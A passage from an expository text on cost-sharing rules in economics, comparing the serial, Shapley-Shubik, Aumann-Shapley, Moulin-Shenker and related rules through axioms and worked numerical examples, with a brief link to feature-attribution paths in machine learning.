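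Neither agent would add a pallet alone, and each would have a reason to back out of an agreement to do it together, so independent agents may find this hard to do. It is easier for someone who controls both demands, such as a firm with two accounts at the warehouse. Under the Shapley-Shubik rule, that firm could cut its bill from 1 to 2/3 by storing two pallets of junk, and agent 3 would pay the difference.

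The serial rule prevents this. Let agent i be the one whose demand was smallest beforehand among the agents who raise their demands. Until time qᵢ, everyone else in the group is still growing, both before and after the change, and the demands outside the group haven't changed. Agent i therefore makes the same payments up to time qᵢ as before, and any later payments add to her share. So at least one member of the group doesn't pay less.

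The Shapley-Shubik rule fails even though each of the orders it averages would pass on its own. In any fixed order, the group member who comes earliest has only outsiders ahead of her, so her share can't fall. But that member is agent 1 in some orders and agent 2 in others. Each agent's share stays the same or rises when she comes before the other, but it can fall when she comes after. If the savings are large enough, both agents pay less on average.

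### How much group monotonicity settles

The serial rule isn't the only method that satisfies group demand monotonicity. Splitting every bill equally also satisfies it, because nobody's share falls when the total rises. Equal division violates the dummy axiom, but some path methods other than the serial rule also satisfy group demand monotonicity. One example is the method in which good 2 grows twice as fast as good 1 and each agent stops on reaching her demand. The proof above still works for this method if agent i is the group member who would have stopped first, rather than the one with the smallest demand.

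This rule is flawed because it treats similar agents differently. For a window 1 metre wide and 1 metre high, it charges 0.75 for the width and 0.25 for the height. A set of axioms that singles out the serial rule must therefore exclude both cross-subsidies and this kind of favouritism.

Yves Sprumont's *Nearly Serial Sharing Methods* (2004) considers agents who contribute different inputs to a joint enterprise and divide its output. Here the axiom requires that if a group of agents cut their contributions, not all of them should receive more. This is the same condition with output in place of cost, stated for a decrease in quantities instead of an increase. It protects the enterprise from partners who agree to hold back their inputs. Combined with more familiar axioms, it leaves only a very small class of methods, which Sprumont calls nearly serial.

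Sprumont (2010), in *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method*, then characterized the serial rule itself, in Friedman and Moulin's version for different goods. The key property in that result is group demand monotonicity, which involves neither equal speeds nor any special protection for small demands. Someone who worries about groups padding their orders therefore has a reason to consider the serial rule, even if they have no opinion about equal speeds or protecting small demands.

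### Sharing gains and losses

The axioms so far concern the agents who change their demands. Moulin and Sprumont (2005), in *On demand responsiveness in additive cost sharing*, study an axiom called Solidarity, which concerns the other agents. It says that when one agent's demand changes, the others should gain together or lose together. So if agent i demands more, agent j should not pay more while agent k pays less.

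The Shapley-Shubik rule can violate this. Suppose agents 1 and 2 again choose the width and height of a window, and agent 3 orders a plank. One van delivers everything, and it costs 1 for each metre of the longer of the window's width and the plank. The total cost is

C = q₁q₂ + max(q₁, q₃).

The window is 1 metre by 1 metre and the plank is 2 metres long. If agent 1 widens the window to 2 metres while agents 2 and 3 keep their demands the same, agent 2's share rises from 0.5 to 1, because each metre of height now needs more glass. Agent 3's share falls from 1.5 to 1, because agent 1 now needs the long van too.

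Whether this is objectionable depends on how far people should be responsible for the particular costs of what they want. In their 2007 survey *Fair allocation of production externalities*, Moulin and Sprumont distinguish two views. Under full responsibility, each agent is responsible for any part of the cost that clearly belongs to her own demand. If the cost is a sum of separate parts, one per agent, each agent pays her own part. Under partial responsibility, only the sizes of the demands matter, and an agent doesn't pay more because her good happens to be expensive. Someone who orders 2 kilograms of gravel would then pay at least as much as someone who orders 1 kilogram of gold, which sounds absurd. The same principle is more attractive for postage, where it means that people don't pay more to send a rural letter than an urban one.

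Under partial responsibility, Solidarity leads to what Moulin and Sprumont call quasi-proportional methods. These divide the bill in proportion to rescaled demands:

yᵢ = C(q) × f(qᵢ)/(f(q₁) + … + f(qₙ)),

where f is a function that never falls. If agent 1 raises her demand, the ratio between agent 2's share and agent 3's stays at f(q₂)/f(q₃), so their shares must rise or fall together. These methods also satisfy group demand monotonicity. When a group of agents raise their demands, neither the total cost nor the group's combined fraction of it falls, so they can't all pay less.

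Under full responsibility, Moulin and Sprumont require Solidarity only when costs are submodular, meaning that a larger order of one good never raises the extra cost of another. For such costs, neither the Shapley-Shubik rule nor the serial rule makes anyone pay more when someone else's demand grows. The restricted axiom characterizes the fixed-flow methods, which include both rules. Most fixed-flow methods fail group demand monotonicity, as the Shapley-Shubik rule did in the warehouse example, but the serial rule satisfies it.

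A quasi-proportional method can therefore protect against group padding, but it makes some agents pay for costs they didn't cause. The serial rule gives the same protection without this cross-subsidy. In the warehouse, however, it does so by increasing pallets and days at the same rate, one pallet for each day, although there is no inherent reason to equate the two.

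## Why does the serial rule depend on units, and can this be repaired?

If the warehouse recorded time in hours instead of days, agent 3's single day would become a demand for 24 units. On the serial path, the two pallet owners would then reach their full demands when agent 3 had reached only one of its 24 hours. The shares would change from 0.5, 0.5 and 1 to about 0.02, 0.02 and 1.96, even though the orders were the same.

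Scale invariance forbids this. It requires that the shares not depend on the unit anyone uses for each good. Formally, take positive numbers λ₁, …, λₙ, write each demand as λᵢqᵢ, and write the same costs in the new units as

C^λ(z) = C(z₁/λ₁, …, zₙ/λₙ).

A rule is scale invariant if it gives the same shares for the new demands and C^λ as for q and C.

The Aumann-Shapley rule passes. In the new units the marginal cost of good i is ∂ᵢC/λᵢ, and the point a fraction t of the way along the diagonal is the same physical bundle as before. Agent i's share is therefore

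λᵢqᵢ ∫₀¹ (1/λᵢ) ∂ᵢC(tq) dt = qᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢC(tq) dt,

which is her old share.

Geometrically, a change of units stretches the box between 0 and q. The stretched box has the same diagonal and edges as before, only rescaled, so the Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik shares stay the same. But the serial path leaves the corner at 45 degrees, and it keeps that angle only if every side stretches by the same factor. Only the ratios between units therefore matter for the serial rule, and converting all the goods from metres to centimetres doesn't change its shares.

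### The window in other units

The window from before is 1 metre wide and 3 metres high, and the serial rule divided its cost of 3 into 0.5 for the width and 2.5 for the height. If we keep the width in metres but measure the height in another unit, agent 2's demand becomes some number s. The glass still costs 3, so the cost function becomes C = 3q₁q₂/s.

If s is at least 1, both quantities grow to 1 together, and agent 1 pays

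∫₀¹ 3t/s dt = 3/(2s).

If s is less than 1, the height stops growing first, at time s, when agent 1 has paid 3s/2. Her width then grows alone from s to 1 at a marginal cost of 3, which adds 3(1 − s) and brings her share to 3 − 3s/2.

| Unit for the height | Agent 2's demand (s) | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 centimetre | 300 | 0.005 | 2.995 |
| 1 metre | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 metres | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
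| 6 metres | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 kilometre | 0.003 | 2.9955 | 0.0045 |

With a very small unit, the width is complete when the height has barely begun. The path then runs close to the edges of the box, as if agent 1 had gone first, and her share approaches 0. With a very large unit, it is as if she had gone last, and her share approaches 3. So whoever picks the unit can give agent 1 any share strictly between 0 and the full cost of 3.

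The row with s = 1 gives the Aumann-Shapley shares because the serial path is the diagonal when we measure each good in units of its own demand. Every demand then equals 1, so all the quantities reach their demands at the same time.

This repair gives up demand monotonicity, because an agent's unit then changes whenever her demand does. When agent 1 tripled her order in the earlier counterexample, her unit tripled too, which tilted the diagonal and lowered her bill. The serial rule keeps its monotonicity only if somebody fixes the units before the orders come in.

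Where the goods have no common unit, as with water and electricity, fixing the units is already a decision about who pays.

### Curved changes of scale

In *Ordinal cost sharing*, Sprumont (1998) proposed a stronger requirement called ordinality, which says the shares must stay the same under essentially any increasing change of scale, including nonlinear ones. For instance, one engineer may describe a pipe by its diameter and another by its cross-sectional area, which grows with the square of the diameter.

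The Aumann-Shapley rule is scale invariant but not ordinal. Wang and Zhu (2002), in *Ordinal proportional cost sharing*, repeat an example of Sprumont's in which the cost is q₁ + √q₂ + q₁√q₂ and both demands are 1. Agent 2's demand is a distance, and the Aumann-Shapley shares are 5/3 and 4/3. If that demand is instead expressed as a travel time equal to the square root of the distance, it is still 1, but the cost becomes q₁ + q₂ + q₁q₂ and the shares become 3/2 each. The diagonal on the new scale is a curve on the old one, where its halfway point, (0.5, 0.5), becomes (0.5, 0.25).

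The Shapley-Shubik rule is ordinal because it uses only the costs of bundles in which each agent has either her whole demand or nothing, and relabelling the quantities in between doesn't change those costs.

Ordinality seems less compelling than scale invariance. Two litres of water are twice one litre, but a rule can't use that fact if its cost shares must stay the same under every nonlinear change of scale. Téjédo and Truchon accept ordinality with the restriction that if two agents' demands enter the cost function symmetrically, any change of scale must treat both in the same way. Otherwise the change would destroy a symmetry that a fair rule ought to respect.

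### Equal speed in money

The Moulin-Shenker rule is an extension of serial sharing that satisfies ordinality. Instead of giving all the agents equal quantities per unit of time, it charges them equal amounts of money per unit of time. The path starts at zero and follows

γᵢ′(t) = 1/∂ᵢC(γ(t)) while γᵢ(t) < qᵢ, and γᵢ′(t) = 0 afterwards.

An agent pays at a rate equal to her marginal cost times her speed, and here that rate is 1 until her demand is met. All agents with unmet demand therefore pay at the same rate, and each receives as much of her own good as her payment buys at the current marginal cost. Her total share equals the time at which she finishes.

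When cost depends only on the sum of the demands, all marginal costs are equal. The speeds are then equal too, so the rule gives the original serial shares.

The choice of units doesn't matter because each agent's charge grows at the same rate in money until she reaches her demand. If agent i switches to a unit half as large, her demand doubles as a number, but each unit costs half as much, so her quantity grows twice as fast and she finishes at the same time. The same holds for a nonlinear change of scale. If her old quantity is f(w), where w is the new one, then the marginal cost on the new scale is f′(w)∂ᵢC, and w grows at speed 1/(f′(w)∂ᵢC). Her old quantity grows f′(w) times as fast as w, so its speed is 1/∂ᵢC, as before.

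Suppose the window also has a frame that costs 1 per metre of width and 1 per metre of height. Then C = q₁ + q₂ + q₁q₂, and the total cost at (1, 3) is 7. The marginal costs are 1 + q₂ and 1 + q₁, which are equal whenever q₁ = q₂, so the Moulin-Shenker path starts at 45 degrees, like the serial path. At 1 metre by 1 metre, the cost is 3 and each agent has paid 1.5. Agent 2 then adds two more metres at 2 each, so the shares are 1.5 and 5.5 under both rules.

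Now measure the height in units of 3 metres. Both demands are 1, and C = q₁ + 3q₂ + 3q₁q₂. The serial rule raises both quantities from 0 to 1 together and charges agent 1

∫₀¹ (1 + 3t) dt = 2.5.

Under the Moulin-Shenker rule, the new unit of height costs three times as much, so the height measured in that unit grows a third as fast. When the width reaches 1 metre, the height is a third of a unit, which is again 1 metre.

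| Rule | Height in metres | Height in units of 3 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | 1.5 and 5.5 | 2.5 and 4.5 |
| Moulin-Shenker | 1.5 and 5.5 | 1.5 and 5.5 |
| Aumann-Shapley | 2.5 and 4.5 | 2.5 and 4.5 |

The Moulin-Shenker rule is also demand monotonic. If an agent demands more, the path stays the same until the moment she would have finished, so she can't finish earlier.

The Moulin-Shenker rule also satisfies the serial principle, which the serial rule does not. Anyone who pays at least as much as agent 1 reaches their full demand no earlier than she does, so any further increase in that person's demand is added after hers is met and doesn't change her share. In the earlier example with the cost q₁ + 10q₂ + q₁q₂, agent 1's serial share rose when agent 2's demand went from 1 unit to 2. Under the Moulin-Shenker rule, the quantity of agent 2's expensive good grows a tenth as fast as the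 quantity of agent 1's, and agent 1 pays 2.2 in both cases.

### Costs that vanish at the start

The differential equation needs conditions on the cost function, so Koster assumes that the marginal costs are continuous and stay between two positive constants. If a good's marginal cost fell to zero, its speed would be infinite.

The plain window, C = q₁q₂, violates this condition because both marginal costs are zero when there is no window yet. Here the equation has infinitely many solutions. Suppose the height is always m times the width. Then a bit of width costs m times as much as an equal bit of height, so the equation requires the height to grow m times as fast as the width, which it does. This holds for any positive m, so every such line from the origin solves the equation. Depending on the line, agent 1's share can be anything between 0 and 3, the same range that the choice of units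 gave under the serial rule.

A small frame cost makes the solution unique but not necessarily reasonable. If the frame costs a per metre of width and b per metre of height, the path leaves the corner with slope a/b, however small a and b are. When both are 0.001, agent 1 pays 0.501 of a bill of 3.004. When the cost for width rises to 0.003, both agents finish together and agent 1 pays 1.503 of a bill of 3.006, so her share triples while the total rises by only 0.002. When costs come almost entirely from the interaction of the goods, I think this way of dividing them is nearly as arbitrary as the choice between metres and feet.

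### Which conditions lead to this rule

Koster reports that Sprumont showed that only the Moulin-Shenker rule satisfies both the serial principle and partial differentiability, which requires each share to have a derivative with respect to each demand. A continuous rule satisfies the serial principle exactly when there are paths along which the agents whose quantities are still growing split every increase in cost equally. Many paths meet this condition, and partial differentiability narrows them to those that produce the Moulin-Shenker rule.

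The case of two agents shows how. Suppose both finish at the same moment. If agent 1 asks for slightly more, she finishes last and pays the full marginal cost, ∂₁C, of the addition. If she asks for slightly less, she finishes first, and the part of the path that the agents pay for jointly becomes shorter. She then saves half the cost of the lost stretch, which per unit of her own good is

½(∂₁C + ∂₂C × γ₂′/γ₁′).

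Her share has a derivative only if these two rates are equal, which requires ∂₁C γ₁′ = ∂₂C γ₂′. This condition, the Moulin-Shenker equation, means that both agents' own marginal costs must accumulate at the same rate.

Koster derived the rule from different conditions, including scale invariance. Two mild conditions require that shares vary continuously with demands and that an agent who demands nothing pays nothing. Null homogeneity requires that if every good has an initial marginal cost of 1, equal and very small demands have almost equal shares. Self-consistency applies when demands are served in two steps. If we first serve part of each agent's demand, chosen so that everyone owes the same amount, and then treat the rest as a new problem, each agent's two payments must add up to her original share.

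The proof uses continuity, self-consistency and the condition on empty orders to show that there is a path along which everyone owes the same. Near zero, we can rescale each good so that its marginal cost is 1, and null homogeneity then implies that the rescaled quantities grow equally. In the original units, each good therefore grows at a rate inversely proportional to its marginal cost. Self-consistency lets us restart the argument at any later point on the path, so the same holds there. The theorem assumes only scale invariance, yet the rule it singles out is fully ordinal.

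### Comparing demands by what they would cost alone

Sprumont's Axial Serial Rule, which Téjédo and Truchon describe, uses money in another way. It replaces each demand with its stand-alone cost, the cost of serving that agent alone, and then applies the Direct Serial Rule to these amounts. In the first stage, each agent receives a quantity whose stand-alone cost equals the smallest stand-alone cost among the agents, and all agents split the cost of producing these quantities together equally.

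For the framed window this again gives 1.5 and 5.5, but the two ordinal rules can disagree. Suppose the cost is q₁ + q₂ + q₁²q₂ and each agent demands one unit. Either agent alone would cost 1, so the Axial Serial Rule splits the total of 3 equally. The Moulin-Shenker rule charges agent 1 about 1.74 and agent 2 about 1.26, because agent 1's good has the higher marginal cost once production is under way, a difference that stand-alone costs don't reflect.

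The Path Serial Rule, which also compares agents by stand-alone cost, is ordinal too, provided that the paths along which the orders shrink change scale together with the goods. But Téjédo and Truchon also show that ordinality doesn't determine how to compare the agents, so the choice of measure needs a separate argument. Multiplying each agent's stand-alone cost by a fixed weight, with equal weights for agents who enter the cost symmetrically, gives a different rule that is still ordinal.

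The serial principle fails when each agent wants several goods. Let the cost be the cube of the total amount of good 1 plus the cube of the total amount of good 2. Agent 1 wants (2, 1) and agent 2 wants (1, 2), so the bill is 27 + 27 = 54, and one of them, say agent 1, pays at most 27. If agent 2 raises his order to (2, 3), the serial principle leaves agent 1's share unchanged. Suppose instead that both agents start by wanting (2, 1). The bill is 72, and equal treatment gives each a share of 36. If agent 2 then moves to (2, 3), agent 1 must still pay 36. The final orders are the same in both cases, but agent 1 pays at most 27 in one and 36 in the other. Téjédo and Truchon conclude that the principle must be weakened, and they keep it only for increases along the chosen paths.

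### The loss of additivity

A path that depends on the cost function generally produces a rule that isn't additive, and serial sharing can't avoid this. Kolpin (1996), in *Multi-product serial cost sharing*, proved that extending the rule to several goods conflicts with additivity. As Téjédo and Truchon state the result precisely, no extension is both additive and scale invariant.

A small example shows the conflict. The table lists four cost functions for two agents who each want one unit. A change of units turns each function into a multiple of the square of total demand, so a scale-invariant extension must give the original serial shares.

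| Cost function | Demands in the new units | Total cost | Agent 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2q₁ + 4q₂)² | 2 and 4 | 36 | 8 |
| 3(2q₁ + 2q₂)² | 2 and 2 | 48 | 24 |
| (2q₁ + q₂)² | 2 and 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 3(2q₁ + 3q₂)² | 2 and 3 | 75 | 24 |

The top two functions add up to 16q₁² + 40q₁q₂ + 28q₂², and so do the bottom two. Under additivity, agent 1 would therefore owe both 32 and 31 for the same cost function.

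The serial rule avoids this problem by giving up scale invariance, and the Moulin-Shenker rule by giving up additivity. To see the effect of giving up additivity, suppose the glazier adds a surcharge of 2 per metre of width to the framed window. An accountant who divides the surcharge separately charges all of it to agent 1, so the shares go from 1.5 and 5.5 to 3.5 and 5.5. But applying the Moulin-Shenker rule to the whole bill of 9 makes each agent pay 4.5. Agent 2 pays 1 less than before because agent 1's good became more expensive. The surcharge slows the growth of the width, so agent 2 adds height while the window is still narrow and each metre of height needs less glass.

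An accountant can thus change the Moulin-Shenker shares by merging or splitting cost items, much as switching units can change the serial shares. Which problem is worse depends on the setting. The serial rule's dependence on units hardly matters when the goods share a natural unit, while a firm whose costs come from many departments may care a good deal about additivity.

Making the proportional approach ordinal also gives up additivity. Sprumont proposed an ordinal proportional method for two agents, and Wang and Zhu extended it to any number. Each agent pays at her own constant rate, set so that all the agents finish together, as they do on the diagonal. For the framed window at (1, 3), the rates are in the ratio 1 to 2, so the shares are about 2.33 and 4.67 on any scale, compared with 2.5 and 4.5 under the Aumann-Shapley rule. The method is undefined when one of the goods is free, because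 no positive rate of payment can match a marginal cost of zero.

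## Does it matter from which end the path starts?

A path method charges costs while an order grows from nothing to its full size. One could also start from the full order, let the agents gradually cancel their demands, and credit each agent with the costs that her cancellations save. The credits again add up to C(q). If the cancellations retrace the original path, each agent's credit equals her original share, because reversing a path only changes the sign of the integral.

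The direction therefore matters only if the instructions for drawing the path lead to a different route from the other end. Shrinking all demands in proportion takes the bundle straight back down the diagonal. Shrinking them at equal speed does not take it back down the serial path. If every demand falls at speed 1 and stops at zero, the bundle at time t is

(max(q₁ − t, 0), …, max(qₙ − t, 0)).

This is the dual serial path, which corresponds to rationing by equal losses. Everyone loses the same amount, except that no one loses more than they claimed. If the claims are 1, 2 and 3 and there are only 3 units to hand out, equal losses gives 0, 1 and 2, while equal gains gives 1 each.

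The dual of a cost function is C*(z) = C(q) − C(q − z), the saving from cancelling z. Applying a rule to C* instead of C gives the dual rule, and a rule is self-dual if it always gives the same shares as its dual. The Aumann-Shapley rule is self-dual. So is the Shapley-Shubik rule, because it averages over all orders of the agents, which include the reverse of each order. The serial rule is not self-dual, and *The dual serial cost-sharing rule* (Albizuri and Zarzuelo, 2007) studies its dual for a single good.

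### The window in reverse

For the window 1 metre wide and 3 metres high, the serial shares were 0.5 for the width and 2.5 for the height. Now let the finished window shrink. At time t it measures 1 − t by 3 − t, and each bit of width removed saves a strip of glass as long as the current height. Agent 1's credit is

∫₀¹ (3 − t) dt = 2.5,

and agent 2's is

∫₀¹ (1 − t) dt = 0.5.

At time 1 the width is zero and no glass is left, so cancelling the remaining 2 metres of height saves nothing. The two agents' shares are swapped compared with the serial path. The dual path is the serial path rotated 180 degrees about the centre of the window, so the area that lay above the path now lies below it. The rotation doesn't change the diagonal, so the Aumann-Shapley shares are 1.5 each in both directions.

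### Exchanging the baseline and the input

The baseline is x′ when we ask "why x rather than x′?" and x when we ask "why x′ rather than x?" Under integrated gradients, exchanging the two points only changes the sign of every share. Under the serial path, the sizes of the shares can change too.

The serial method can rank features differently depending on which end the path starts from. For the model F = x₁x₂ with x′ = (0, 0) and x = (1, 3), starting at x′ explains why the output is 3 rather than 0, and gives feature 2 five times as much credit as feature 1. Starting at x explains why the output is 0 rather than 3, and assigns −2.5 to feature 1 and −0.5 to feature 2, so feature 1 now has the larger attribution by a factor of five.

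Starting the serial path from the other end can change whether a feature seems to have raised or lowered the output. Suppose F = x₁x₂ − x₁ and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 2. Going up, the serial shares are −0.5 for feature 1 and 2.5 for feature 2, so feature 1 seems to have lowered the output. Going down, the shares are 1.5 and 0.5, so feature 1 seems to account for most of the increase. The diagonal path gives 0.5 and 1.5 in both directions.

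Swapping the baseline and the input is different from choosing a new baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains the output of x₁x₂ at (1, 1) and gets one half for each feature from the baseline (0, 0), but 0 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2 from the baseline (1, 0). That difference is reasonable because feature 1 doesn't change in the second comparison. A swap keeps the same two points and the same changes, so different answers are harder to justify.

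Statisticians have a similar problem with the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which divides the gap between two groups' average outcomes into a part explained by their characteristics and an unexplained part. The explained part is the difference in average characteristics multiplied by the regression slopes for one group, the reference group. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) works out when switching the reference group reverses the sign of either part. Suppose the groups differ by two years of average experience, and a year of experience adds 1 to wages in one group and subtracts 1 in the other. The explained part is then 2 or −2, depending on the reference group. Choosing a reference group means choosing a path along the edges, with either the characteristics or the slopes changing first.

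Averaging the two orders removes the problem. *DeltaTrace* (2026) does this to compare two runs of the same language model. The output of an attention layer is a product of weights and values, and both can change between runs. The method multiplies the change in the weights by the mean of the old and new values, and the change in the values by the mean of the old and new weights. For the window, the 1-metre change in width is multiplied by the average height of 1.5 metres, which again gives 1.5 for each dimension. Swapping the runs changes only the signs of these contributions.

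How much this counts against the serial path depends on whether one end is a natural starting point. An empty order is one, and perhaps a black image is too. But when we compare two loan applicants, or a firm's import spending in two quarters, we have no more reason to start from one than from the other.

### What the dual rule gains and loses

The argument for the dual rule is that all agents are sometimes jointly responsible for the cost of the last units. In *The a-serial cost sharing rule*, Albizuri and Álvarez-Mozos consider two agents who want 3 and 5 units when the first six units are free and each later unit costs 1. The total cost is 2, and the serial rule charges all of it to the agent who wants 5. But neither agent alone would have caused any cost, so one can argue that both should pay. The dual serial rule charges them 1 each.

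The dual serial rule loses the serial rule's protection of small demands. With C(Q) = Q² and demands of 1, 2 and 3, the dual serial shares are 9, 13 and 14. If agent 3 asks for 4 units instead of 3, the shares become 11, 17 and 21. The other two agents pay 6 of the extra 13, whereas under the serial rule they would pay none of it.

When the goods differ, the dual rule also violates demand monotonicity. In the earlier counterexample to the Aumann-Shapley rule, with C = q₁q₂/(q₁ + q₂), agent 1 raises her demand from 1 to 3. Her dual serial share falls from 0.25 to about 0.03, an even larger drop than under the Aumann-Shapley rule. Along the dual path, read upwards, the largest demand grows alone at first, and the others join later so that all finish together. Agent 1's first two units therefore cost nothing, because none of good 2 has been produced yet. Her larger demand extends the path at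 its beginning rather than its end, which changes the price of all the later units.

### The decreasing serial rule

*Decreasing Serial Cost Sharing under Economies of Scale* (de Frutos, 1998) proposes a rule for a single good that is easy to confuse with the dual because it also begins with the largest demand. The rule first charges each of the n agents an equal share of the cost of meeting the largest demand, qₙ, for everyone. Agent n pays this share, C(nqₙ)/n. The rule then lowers the other agents to the second-largest demand and splits the resulting reduction in cost equally among them, and so on down to agent 1.

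The table compares the routes for C(Q) = Q² and demands of 1, 2 and 3.

| Rule | Corners of the route | Cost at each corner | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | (0,0,0), (1,1,1), (1,2,2), (1,2,3) | 0, 9, 25, 36 | 3, 11, 22 |
| Dual serial | (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,2), (1,2,3) | 0, 1, 9, 36 | 9, 13, 14 |
| Decreasing serial | (0,0,0), (3,3,3), (2,2,3), (1,2,3) | 0, 81, 49, 36 | −2, 11, 27 |

The decreasing serial route goes past the order and then back to it, so it uses the cost of nine units when the agents want only six. With rising marginal costs, the refunds on the way back come from the steepest part of the cost curve, so agent 1 receives 2 instead of paying. In the cubic example, the total bill is 216, but Ann would pay 500 and Bo would receive 284.

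De Frutos intended the rule for economies of scale, where marginal costs fall and the refunds are small. Her argument is that a large order then does the most to lower everyone's average cost, so the agent who places it should get the largest saving. She takes the cost √Q and demands of 3, 9 and 18 to show how average cost pricing fails to do this. The payments under the three rules are:

| Demand | Cost if served alone | Average cost | Serial | Decreasing serial |
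|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 1.64 | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| 18 | 4.24 | 3.29 | 2.69 | 2.45 |

Under average cost, the largest demander saves the least, about 0.96. De Frutos also says that the ordinary serial rule gives the largest saving to the smallest demander. In this example, that is true only of savings as a percentage of stand-alone cost, which are 42, 40 and 37 per cent from the smallest demander to the largest. In absolute terms, the largest demander saves the most. Under the decreasing rule, the percentages are 28, 41 and 42.

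The rule reverses the direction of independence, so each share depends only on the agent's own demand and larger ones. It also has a serious flaw, as de Frutos herself points out, because it can charge an agent more than her stand-alone cost. If two agents want 50 and 3 units, and producing Q units costs √Q, they pay 5 and 2.28, although the second could have bought her 3 units alone for 1.73. Adding a third agent who wants 10 units would bring all three shares below stand-alone cost. Hougaard and Thorlund-Petersen (2000), in *The stand-alone test and decreasing serial cost sharing*, give conditions on the cost function and the spread of demands that rule out such overcharging.

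*Decreasing Serial Cost Sharing* (Hougaard and Østerdal, 2007) shows that the decreasing serial rule is the only one that satisfies three axioms, among rules whose shares vary continuously with the cost function and that never charge more for a smaller demand than for a larger one. The first two axioms are Additivity and Separable Costs, which requires that if every unit costs the same, each person pays that price for each unit they demand. The ordinary serial rule also satisfies these two, so only the third axiom, Plateau Cost, distinguishes the two rules.

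Plateau Cost concerns bills that charge 1 per unit up to a maximum of t. If n times the largest demand would reach the maximum, the largest demander pays t/n. The axiom then removes her, lowers the maximum by the size of her demand, and requires the same rule to divide the cost among the rest, with a constant added so that the shares cover the bill. This comes close to stating the rule itself as an axiom. Oddly, it also means that if one agent wants t units and the other wants nothing, each pays t/2, whereas the ordinary serial rule would charge the second agent nothing.

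### Mixed and self-dual rules

If the ordinary serial rule suits rising marginal costs and the decreasing one suits falling marginal costs, both rules could be used for a cost function whose marginal costs rise in some places and fall in others. *Mixed serial cost sharing* (2001), also by Hougaard and Thorlund-Petersen, splits the cost function into convex and concave parts, then applies the ordinary rule to the convex part and the decreasing rule to the concave part. This avoids the negative shares, but Hougaard and Østerdal note that the mixed rule isn't additive.

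A small example shows why no rule of this kind can be additive. Suppose every unit costs 1 and the demands are 1 and 3, so the agents pay 1 and 3. An accountant could record the cost of the first three units separately from the cost of the fourth. The first part has falling marginal costs, so the decreasing rule applies and charges each agent 1.5. The second has rising marginal costs, so the serial rule applies and charges all of it to agent 2. The agents now pay 1.5 and 2.5 in total.

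M. Josune Albizuri's self-dual serial rule instead combines the serial rule with its dual, and it stays additive. It splits each demand in half. Agents receive the first halves by equal gains, paying for the cheapest or earliest units, and the second halves by equal losses, paying for the last units. *The α-serial cost-sharing rule* (Albizuri, 2010) lets the first part be any fraction α of each demand, so α = 1 gives the serial rule and α = 0 gives its dual.

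For two agents who want the same good, the self-dual serial rule is the same as the Shapley-Shubik rule. The smaller demander pays the average of the cost it adds when served first, C(q₁), and the cost it adds when served last, C(Q) − C(Q − q₁). In the cubic example, Bo pays 46 under both rules.

With C(Q) = Q², all self-dual additive rules coincide even for three agents. Marginal cost rises in a straight line, and for every early unit an agent receives an equally late one, so on average she pays the same per unit as everyone else. Demands of 1, 2 and 3 therefore always lead to shares of 6, 12 and 18. A cubic cost separates the rules:

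| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 9 | 58 | 149 |
| Dual serial | 63 | 76 | 77 |
| Self-dual serial | 42.75 | 73 | 100.25 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 40 | 74 | 102 |
| Aumann-Shapley | 36 | 72 | 108 |

The self-dual rule gives the same answer from both ends, but the small demanders lose their protection. Albizuri replaces independence of larger demands with a weaker axiom. If the larger demanders ask for less, the units that disappear from the calculation can come from partway along the cost curve instead of the end, and α determines where.

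The self-dual method, which applies equal gains and then equal losses, also makes rationing depend on the order of events. With claims of 1, 2 and 3 and a supply of 3 units, it awards 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the supply then turns out to be only 1.5 units, applying the method to the original claims gives everyone 0.5, but applying it to the first awards gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, uses the term "composition down" for the requirement that these two results agree. Composition up is the corresponding requirement for a supply that turns out larger than expected.

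Schlegel found all the rationing methods that satisfy both requirements, treat equal claims equally, and give any two claimants the same amounts when they divide their joint award between themselves. They form a single family with a parameter θ. For finite θ other than zero, each claim cᵢ receives the amount xᵢ that solves

e^(θxᵢ) − 1 = λ(e^(θcᵢ) − 1),

where λ is the same for everyone and makes the awards add up to the supply. As θ falls towards −∞ the method approaches equal gains, as θ rises towards +∞ it approaches equal losses, and θ = 0 is proportional division. An earlier conjecture held that only these three methods had the properties.

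Each θ also gives a path for cost sharing. For the window, agent 1 pays 0.5 at θ = −∞, about 1.05 at θ = −1, 1.5 at θ = 0, about 1.95 at θ = 1 and 2.5 at θ = +∞. Starting the path from the other end changes θ to −θ. Only θ = 0 is unchanged, so proportional rationing, which gives the diagonal path, is the only rule that satisfies both self-duality and Schlegel's other requirements.

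## Which axioms single out each rule?

Friedman and Moulin answered this question for rules that satisfy additivity and the dummy axiom. They considered four further axioms. Two are scale invariance and demand monotonicity. The other two apply only to homogeneous goods, where cost depends on the sum of the demands:

- Average cost pricing: everyone pays C(Q)/Q per unit.
- Upper bound: agent i pays at most C(nqᵢ), the cost of giving everyone as much as she asked for. Here n counts the agents whose demands enter the total.

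Three pairs of these axioms lead to familiar rules.

| Axioms added to additivity and dummy | Rules that satisfy them |
|---|---|
| Scale invariance and demand monotonicity | Random-order rules |
| Demand monotonicity and the upper bound | Serial rule |
| Scale invariance and average cost pricing | Aumann-Shapley rule |

A random-order rule adds whole demands one at a time, in an order drawn by lottery, and charges each agent the expected extra cost of their demand. The Shapley-Shubik rule gives every order the same chance, so a symmetry axiom singles it out from the other random-order rules. Friedman and Moulin also showed that no other combination of the four axioms is compatible with additivity and dummy.

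### A well with three free units

Suppose a well gives three units of water a day for free and each further unit costs 1 to bring in by truck, so C(Q) = max(0, Q − 3). Three households want 1, 1 and 4 units, so the bill is 3.

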